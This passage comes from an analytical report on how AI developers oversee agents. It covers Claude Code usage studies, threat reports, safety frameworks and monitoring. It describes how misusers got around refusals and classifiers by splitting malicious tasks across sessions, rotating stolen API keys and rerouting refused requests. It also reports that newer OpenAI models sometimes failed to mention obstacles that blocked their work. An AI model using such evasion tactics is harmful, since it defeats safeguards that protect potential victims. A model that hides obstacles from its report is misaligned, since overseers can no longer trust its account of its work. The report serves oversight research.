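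The figures for human involvement could be too high or too low. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it detected no human involvement, but sometimes detected involvement where there was none, for example when a transcript contained a person's message that the agent was only moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds. But the figures could also miss human checks that take place in the builder's own software, where Anthropic can't see them. If the shop has an employee approve each refund before its code moves the money, the API traffic might show only a call, a pause and a confirmation.

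The sample also gives more weight to long sessions. An agent that makes 100 file edits contributes, on average, 25 times as many calls to the sample as a refund agent that makes four. So "almost half" is software's share of agents' activity, not of deployed agents. Anthropic also leaves out groups of calls that come from too few customers, so some rare uses don't appear.

### What Claude Code added

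Anthropic can link the requests in a Claude Code session, so it can measure how long each turn lasts, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat.

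The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent with bigger tasks. Changes in who was using the product may also have affected turn length. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic thinks this may help explain the later fall. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

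People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop checking each action in advance and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. The figures don't measure how many of those turns needed an interruption.

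On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 of Claude's stops, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

The two sources could answer different questions:

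| Question | Single calls on the public API | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|
| What work do agents do for different kinds of customers? | Yes, for thousands of customers | Mostly limited to software |
| How long does the agent work before it stops? | No | Yes |
| Do people supervise it differently as they gain experience? | No | Yes |
| Who stops the work, and why? | No | Yes |
| Does supervision change as tasks get harder? | Only as an estimate for each call | Yes, from questions and interruptions |

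Joining API requests into sessions would help Anthropic answer only some of the questions that the API data left open. Anthropic could estimate how long other companies' agents run, but it still wouldn't know whether a user had manually approved an action or had set the agent to skip approvals, unless the builder's scaffold included this in the request text. Anthropic can see this in Claude Code because it built the approval screen as well as the agent loop.

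That also limits what the study can show about outside builders' agents. Claude Code is a finished product that Anthropic sells to users, whereas the shop's agent would have its own screens and approval rules even if it ran on Anthropic's hosted service. Claude Managed Agents did not exist when Anthropic collected the data. Its session log would solve the linkage problem, but Anthropic still would not see an employee's approval in the shop's own software.

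### A closer look at 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's second study of Claude Code, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It examines who makes the decisions in a session and whether the work succeeds. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and assigned each one to Claude or to the user. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

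A typical session had about four exchanges. Each user message led to around ten actions by Claude on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Users who seemed to be experts in the task got about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output per message, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

The researchers counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and people with at least intermediate expertise in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors, but they rely on a model's rating of expertise from the transcript.

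Anthropic's check of these judgements is the most useful part of the study for oversight. Claude Code automatically records some facts about each session, including whether lines of code were added or deleted. These records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as writing or changing code. The API study had no comparable records for the refund or the cryptocurrency trade, because another company's software carried those out.

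Even so, Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards. The study also left out non-interactive sessions, in which no person exchanges messages with the agent, though Anthropic acknowledges that these are a substantial share of activity. Monitoring would be most valuable in these sessions because users are least likely to notice a problem in them.

### How the companies found misuse

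Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports describing misuse their investigators have found. Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* begins with a criminal who used Claude Code to break into computer networks, steal data and demand money. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic could describe every stage, from the search for vulnerable systems to the ransom notes. It also recovered the gist of a file of standing instructions in which the criminal claimed to be an authorised security tester.

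Anthropic banned the accounts and then began developing a classifier and another detection method so that its standard checks would catch similar behaviour. Its existing checks had evidently not stopped the campaign before it reached many victims.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed three months later. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and automated 80–90% of the work. Estimating that share requires seeing what the people and the agent each did over a whole operation, which Anthropic's sample of single API calls could not have shown.

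Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers a much wider range of cases from December 2025 to August 2026. OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) is a more recent example. The table shows how some of these investigations began:

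| Activity | Product used | What alerted the company | What it could reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs obtained by North Korean workers under false identities (Anthropic, 2025) | Claude | Public reporting, then intelligence from partners | The work the accounts did, 61% of it front-end programming |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia (Anthropic, 2026) | Claude, including Claude Code | Its own detection systems | A network of about 1,000 fake accounts and the software that ran it |
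| Fake news in Bangladesh (Anthropic, 2026) | Claude's API, through a custom script | Its own investigations | 29 Claude accounts and at least 1,500 invented headlines |
| Propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic (Anthropic, 2026) | Claude | A tip from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner | The station's daily production and its links to Russian state media |
| Coordinated political posts in Kenya (Anthropic, 2026) | Claude | A tip from OpenAI | Posts written in batches of 50, and the topics they promoted |
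| Research that could make a virus more dangerous (Anthropic, 2026) | Claude, through another company's platform | A classifier that blocked a request | A platform that served dozens of researchers and hid their location |
| Investment and romance scams run from Cambodia (OpenAI, 2026) | ChatGPT | A lead from WhatsApp | Several kinds of scam by one organised group |

Outside tips were important because some misuse looks ordinary in a transcript. The North Korean workers mostly asked for help with normal programming. The problem was who they were, which outsiders had discovered. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) also used outside evidence, connecting ChatGPT accounts to groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. In at least one case, someone had reportedly used the same email address to register with ChatGPT and to send phishing messages. OpenAI (2025)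 linked other accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their work on Telegram.

The Bangladesh case shows that investigators can learn a lot from ordinary API traffic. A custom program repeatedly asked Claude for the same package of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic could recognise the format and count the output even though it hadn't built any of the scaffold. Once a company suspects an account, it can look through everything that account sent and has less need for session identifiers. First-party agents may help more earlier on, when the company is still looking for suspicious activity among millions of requests.

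A dating-app fraud also shows how much a model developer's findings can depend on which part of an operation it sees. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Anthropic found that the instructions looked like those of a normal role-play app and that no single exchange revealed the deception. But the studio behind the apps had also used Claude to build them. Anthropic could describe features that existed only to deceive the app stores' reviewers, probably in part because it could examine that work.

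OpenAI's cases reveal less about agents because most of them concern people using ChatGPT directly. However, Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* notes that some of the misuse OpenAI described in February 2026 also involved its API. In one of those cases, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a fake dating agency used both an automated chatbot and messages that people wrote with ChatGPT's help.

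### Where the investigators lost sight of the activity

Some people spread their work across many sessions to hide its purpose. A group in Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for weapons, with separate instances of Claude writing code, doing research and reviewing the results. Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but not all. It eventually pieced together that the group had test-fired a rocket and come back within hours to ask why the test failed. An Iranian group made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions.

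A session identifier would not have been enough in these cases, because Anthropic had to link different sessions, and often different accounts, to the same people.

Stolen API keys make that harder. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys belonging to Anthropic's customers, and switched between keys so the requests would blend in with the owners' normal traffic. Resellers cause a similar problem. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, and Anthropic's account records would not have identified them.

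Zero data retention also hid some activity. The platform in the virus research case sent its traffic through a service with zero retention. When Claude refused a request, the platform's developers sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic discovered the platform only because a classifier blocked a grant application that arrived by another route. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

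Stored data was more useful in another biological investigation. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considered adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. A search like this needs past transcripts, which are normally available under Anthropic's default retention rules.

No single company sees everything an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that malicious activity is rarely confined to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Anthropic says it can't see influence operations once they go live, and it couldn't identify all the channels that had published the Bangladeshi videos. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write software for a national surveillance system. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system,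 which runs on local models, kept working.

### The cases that nobody caught

The most serious cyberattacks in the 2025 reports involved Claude Code, but the published cases can't show whether first-party agents make misuse easier to find, because they include only misuse that a company noticed and decided to write about. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases for its 2026 report and that they "aren't typical misuse".

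Suppose M is the number of times people misuse a product, d is the share that the company detects, and s is the share of those that it publishes. The number of published cases is then

P = M × d × s

Readers know only how many cases a company publishes. Suppose a company publishes every case of misuse it detects, 100 involving its own agent and 20 involving agents on its API. Each product may have had 1,000 cases, of which the company detected 10% in its own agent and 2% on the API. That would support the argument that first-party agents improve oversight. Or the company may have detected 2% of cases in both, with 5,000 cases in its own agent and 1,000 on the API, which would mean that its own agent attracted five times as much misuse.

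A product like Claude Code may attract some misuse because it can already run commands, edit files and work from saved instructions, so a criminal doesn't have to write a scaffold. The extortionist in 2025 relied on all of these features. But attackers can also download free frameworks such as PentAGI, which Anthropic found in several of its 2026 cases. Without Claude Code, some attackers would probably use those frameworks instead, and the model developer might see less of what they did.

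A better test would measure how much misuse a company misses. Tamkin and colleagues did something close to this for chats. They had a model score a random sample of Claude.ai conversations for how concerning they were, and compared the scores with the results from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The two broadly agreed across groups of conversations, with a correlation of 0.71, but in one group, where users asked for unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. The classifiers also flagged harmless conversations, including requests for help with CVs and discussions of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

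This method treats the model's score as the correct answer, so it would miss anything that fooled both the model and the classifiers. Misuse by agents may be especially likely to fool both, since people can divide it into steps that look harmless. A company could instead have testers carry out known misuse through its own agent and through an outside scaffold on its API, and compare how often it caught each. Neither the 2026 usage studies nor the threat reports include such detection rates.

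## What safety frameworks assess when a model is turned into an agent

The fourth premise of the oversight argument is that model developers use their safety frameworks to act on what monitoring finds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the non-profit AI safety organisation METR, lists twelve companies that have published such a framework. It describes these frameworks as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying state-of-the-art models acceptable. The definition concerns models, but the shop's refund agent also has a scaffold, four tools and permission to pay out money, so a company could assess the model thoroughly without learning much about the rest of the agent.

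### From safety levels to risk reports

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic had to apply stronger security and safeguards to models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) scored each model's risk in four areas, before and after safety measures. OpenAI would release a model only if every score after those measures was "medium" or lower.

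Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* summarises it as a set of "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, with corresponding safeguards.

All three companies have since revised their frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

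Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on safety levels and more on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These reports cover all of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic (2026) listed this version of the policy, 3.4, as current on 2 December.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers the capabilities of "frontier AI models". In *Frontier safety*, the company promises to watch for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's lifecycle. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk welcomes the latest version's stricter security standard but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

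The following table compares the first and current versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks. "Effective compute" is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train a model without improvements in training methods.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | Models | Frontier models, some agentic systems, and some changes to how it deploys a model | Models | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones |
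| Scaffolds in testing | Tailored prompts and "language model programs" | The best scaffolds available | Scaffolds and tools, among other techniques | Each Risk Report describes the tests |
| What leads to a new assessment | Any non-trivial change in capability, such as after effective compute more than doubles | A new frontier model, a much more capable agentic system, or a significant new feature | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | The regular three-to-six-month cycle, or a significantly more capable model |
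| Monitoring after release | Helps to update tests and scores | One of three main kinds of safeguard against malicious users | Automated detection of misuse | Each Risk Report describes the safeguards and how well they work |

### Scaffolds in the tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have included scaffolds in their testing from the start. They want to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so testers try to bring out its best performance, a process called capability elicitation. In 2023 Anthropic classed a model as dangerous if work such as "fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use, and prompt engineering" could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost. A scaffold could therefore raise a model's safety level, but Anthropic assigned that level to the model itself.

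OpenAI now tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings and "the best presently-available scaffolds". Its tests for biological weapons include how well the system works with relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online. Its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks refers to a "tool-augmented model", meaning one that can use tools as well as write text.

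OpenAI regards the result of any such test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better scaffolds. It promises to follow new techniques and reassess its tests "as needed".

Anthropic's 2023 policy instead scheduled tests by time, requiring new ones every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. In a review of that policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) said that it had completed its latest tests three days late so that its teams could improve their elicitation, and that it was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explained that the company used months to measure improvements in tools and fine-tuning because it could not measure their effect more precisely.

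Six months can be a long time for scaffolds. Less than six months separated the publication of ReAct from the launch of AutoGPT.

According to the same review, some of Anthropic's tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, even though the company had committed to strong elicitation. Anthropic thought it unlikely that these gaps had led it to underestimate its models substantially, and it began tracking them.

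### When a new product needs a new assessment

OpenAI's current framework has a clearer rule for agents than Anthropic's. It applies to any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. It also applies when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, such as by allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding "significant new features". Neither rule appeared in the 2023 version.

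The rule about new features applies only if the change makes OpenAI's existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". The Safety Advisory Group decides in unclear cases.

OpenAI's hosted agent service, the Agents API, shows how much judgement this leaves to the company. Its agents can create subagents, run code in a sandbox with internet access, and schedule their own follow-up work. These could count as significant new features, but one could also argue that OpenAI had already tested the models with scaffolds at least as powerful, so the existing reports still applied. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", but it doesn't promise to publish decisions that a product needs no new assessment. If it publishes nothing about a product, outsiders can't tell whether the group considered the question.

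Anthropic's policy ties assessments more closely to models. Between regular Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A new agent service that ran an existing model would meet neither condition, so Anthropic could wait until the next regular report to cover it.

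That report should still cover some of an agent service's risks. Anthropic recommends that developers of sufficiently dangerous models show that their customers' "usage of product surfaces" won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. An agent service is one of those surfaces. Anthropic also sets a threshold, based partly on how people use AI, for systems that could sabotage an organisation because people rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. It expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where models could affect how their successors are trained and tested.

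### Computer use and the other agent releases

OpenAI has reassessed an existing model because builders were about to use it in a new way. In March 2025 it added computer use to its API, powered by the same model as Operator, its agent for using websites. OpenAI had already tested that model for misuse, mistakes and the severe risks of frontier models. Builders could now have it operate programs on a computer as well as websites, so OpenAI ran more safety evaluations and had people attack the system to find its weaknesses. It published the details in an updated system card, which describes a model's abilities, risks and tests.

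OpenAI also added checks for prompt injection, confirmation requests before sensitive actions, and tools to help builders isolate the agent from their other systems. It recommended human oversight, warning that the model completed only 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of general computer use, compared with 72.4% for people.

The Agents SDK came out the same day, along with web search and file search for the Responses API. OpenAI's announcement mentions no extra safety evaluations for any of them. There is a reasonable case for treating the SDK differently from computer use. The SDK is a code library that runs a loop builders could already write themselves, while computer use gave them a specially trained model that had previously been available only inside a finished OpenAI product.

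OpenAI released function calling in June 2023 and the Assistants API six weeks before it published the first version of its framework, so neither version was in effect when these products launched. When it launched function calling, OpenAI warned builders about malicious text in tool outputs, which was useful advice but not an assessment of severe risks.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gave examples of releases for which the company had published findings: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Operator and deep research are agents that OpenAI built and ran for its own users. None of the six is an API tool or code library for building agents. Among the parts OpenAI sold to developers for that purpose, computer use is the only clear example of one with a published assessment.

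The Agents API launched in September 2026, a week after OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work. Agents that run on Astra through the service should therefore get that monitoring, but OpenAI introduced it with the model, so it is not evidence that OpenAI assessed the service separately.

### What the AI Agent Index found for Agent Builder

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a public catalogue hosted by MIT, records what companies disclose about their agents. Its entry *Agent Builder* covers OpenAI's short-lived canvas for drawing agent workflows. The entry links to archived copies of public documents found in a search for information on the product's design, autonomy, safety and developer.

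The entry for Agent Builder lists the Preparedness Framework as the safety framework that applied to it. But the entry has "None found" for the risks OpenAI had evaluated, the results of internal safety tests, and any testing by outsiders.

Some safeguards were available. Builders could add one step that checked for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's rules), personal data or made-up answers, and another that waited for a person's approval. Code ran in a sandbox.

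The compilers rated Agent Builder itself at autonomy level 1 because the user controlled the design directly. They rated the agents people made with it at around level 4, where a person mainly approves or rejects what the agent does. The design tool's rating alone would therefore be a poor guide to how independently its agents could work.

"None found" means that the compilers found no public evidence. OpenAI may have tested Agent Builder privately, and it had already assessed many of its models. The missing evidence matters less if a good assessment of the model also covers the agents people build with it.

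### Can one test cover every builder's agent?

Suppose C(m, s) is the highest level of dangerous capability that model m reaches in scaffold s. A developer tests the model in a set of scaffolds T and takes the highest result:

Ĉ(m) = max C(m, s), over all scaffolds s in T

Safeguards strong enough for Ĉ(m) should also be strong enough for any builder whose scaffold gets less out of the model. The shop's refund loop will not make a model better at hacking than a scaffold that OpenAI's testers designed for hacking would. This reasoning applies even to scaffolds the developer will never see, so the developer doesn't have to inspect thousands of builders' scaffolds.

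This is a good argument for testing models with strong scaffolds. It also makes the move to first-party agents less important for this part of a safety framework, because the developer can estimate a model's dangerous capabilities without knowing how any particular builder uses it.

The argument fails if a builder finds a scaffold that works better than any in T. OpenAI accepts that this can happen when it describes its results as a lower bound. Claude 4 Sonnet's results in MCPVerse showed that scaffolds can make a large difference even on ordinary tasks.

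Anthropic's 2023 policy set warning thresholds below the level the company considered dangerous, to leave a margin for error. If a deployed model turned out to be more capable than the tests had suggested, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

Tools and permissions are a harder problem, because how much damage a model can do depends heavily on what the builder connects it to. One shop might let its agent refund any amount while another sets a limit of £50, and testing the model won't reveal that limit. The same is true of more serious risks. A model meets one of OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" to make a biological threat without human help. Testers can try this with the equipment they have, but not with every laboratory system that a builder might connect later.

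Several agents working together may also do things that a single agent cannot. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it could be "hard to predict the capabilities of a large collection of models working together". If the agents use models from different companies, each company might test its own model carefully without anyone testing the combination.

A capability test also can't show whether the safeguards work in the builder's scaffold. For Anthropic's more dangerous models, its 2023 policy required a separate test of safeguards, in which experts tried to cause harm under realistic conditions with the model's safety training and misuse detection in place. The test had to cover every "modality" in which Anthropic offered the model, such as an API or a fine-tuning service. A modern version could compare a hosted agent with the same model in a builder's own loop.

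### Safeguards in the scaffold

OpenAI's framework includes a list of possible safeguards against a model that acts against people's wishes. The list includes a second model that supervises the agent's actions, human approval, a log that nobody can edit, and limits on the agent's credentials, files and internet access. OpenAI presents these as examples rather than requirements. Most of them belong in the scaffold or the sandbox, so their reach depends on who runs those parts:

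| Where the safeguard is | Example | Which agents it covers |
|---|---|---|
| In the model | Training to refuse dangerous requests | All agents that use that version of the model |
| On the model developer's servers | Classifiers that check prompts and replies | Agents whose requests go through those servers |
| In the model developer's scaffold | Extra instructions, or a review of each action | Agents that use that scaffold |
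| In the builder's own systems | A limit on refunds | That builder's agents |

A model developer that hosts agents can itself apply safeguards from the third row, such as Anthropic's credential vault or OpenAI's automatic review of tool requests. A company that runs its own agent loop would have to build or buy equivalents.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in its coding agent, Codex, by adding instructions.

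The instructions are in Codex, so a builder who uses GPT-6.2 Astra with another scaffold doesn't get them automatically. Suppose the shop runs Astra in its own loop and someone deletes the refund policy file. The agent might refund the kettle and write a confident closing message without mentioning that it never saw the policy. If the shop knew about this problem, it could add a similar instruction, and it could look for an example in the Codex scaffold's code, which is public.

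OpenAI's Agents API also runs the Codex scaffold, so OpenAI could fix the behaviour there for many builders at once without retraining the model. This is a safety advantage of first-party scaffolds. But a test in Codex alone could then make the model look more candid than it would be in the shop's loop. OpenAI would need results with and without the added instructions to know how the model behaves for each builder.

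### What the companies do with monitoring results

In 2023 OpenAI planned to use monitoring as evidence about a model's risks. It wrote that monitoring real misuse would "inform updates to our evaluations as necessary", and its sample scorecard for persuasion included the share of users using the model for political persuasion. Usage monitoring could have helped determine whether OpenAI considered a model safe to release.

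OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025, saying persuasion didn't fit its safety framework's definition of severe harm. The company now deals with influence operations through its usage rules and investigations.

In the current framework, monitoring is mainly a safeguard. OpenAI may argue that a dangerous model is safe to release because its monitors can stop malicious users "before they have achieved an unacceptable scale of harm". To support this, it suggests having testers attack the monitoring system and measuring its precision (the share of flagged cases that are misuse) and its recall, or detection rate (the share of all misuse that it flags). OpenAI's and Anthropic's published threat reports leave out recall. OpenAI commits to reviewing whether its safeguards are still sufficient if it finds good evidence that one isn't working.

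First-party agents could raise recall by making sessions easier to link, but OpenAI would have to measure how much the extra information helps.

Anthropic's framework has probably affected what data the company keeps. In 2023, Anthropic committed that prompts and replies would be kept for at least 30 days for models at its third safety level. The commitment allowed customers to store them, for example in a cloud account, much as Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards did three years later.

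In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, a goal in the safety roadmap that its policy requires. Two months later, it introduced its 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove that the report led to the rule. The rule depends on which model a customer uses, so it covers agent loops that customers build themselves as well as hosted agents.

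Anthropic's most ambitious monitoring plans concern its own staff and agents. The company aims for an "eyes on everything" state in which it logs all critical AI development work and has AI check the logs for problems. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a detailed appendix on monitoring internal use and argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through use inside the company.

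Most of the misuse that the companies have caught is also too small to fall under these frameworks. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 caused serious harm, but not on that scale, and Anthropic could ban the accounts under its ordinary usage rules. Investigators may still use such cases to judge how capable a model is, but the frameworks don't require a company to reassess a model each time it catches someone using the model for crime.

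Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to adopt a broader definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and a California law. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The refund agent still falls far short of this threshold, since the shop would have to refund roughly 20 million kettles by mistake to lose $1 billion.

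To meet these rules, OpenAI again treats test results as a lower bound because scaffolds are improving, and it uses monitoring after release to help assess risk. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it promises to update its report on a model if the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". A hosted agent service is an integration into OpenAI's systems, but a builder's own scaffold could count only as a "use", and only if OpenAI learned enough about it.

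The same document covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing a model beforehand. A year after dropping persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had included a closely related risk in its legal framework, with monitoring as the main safeguard.
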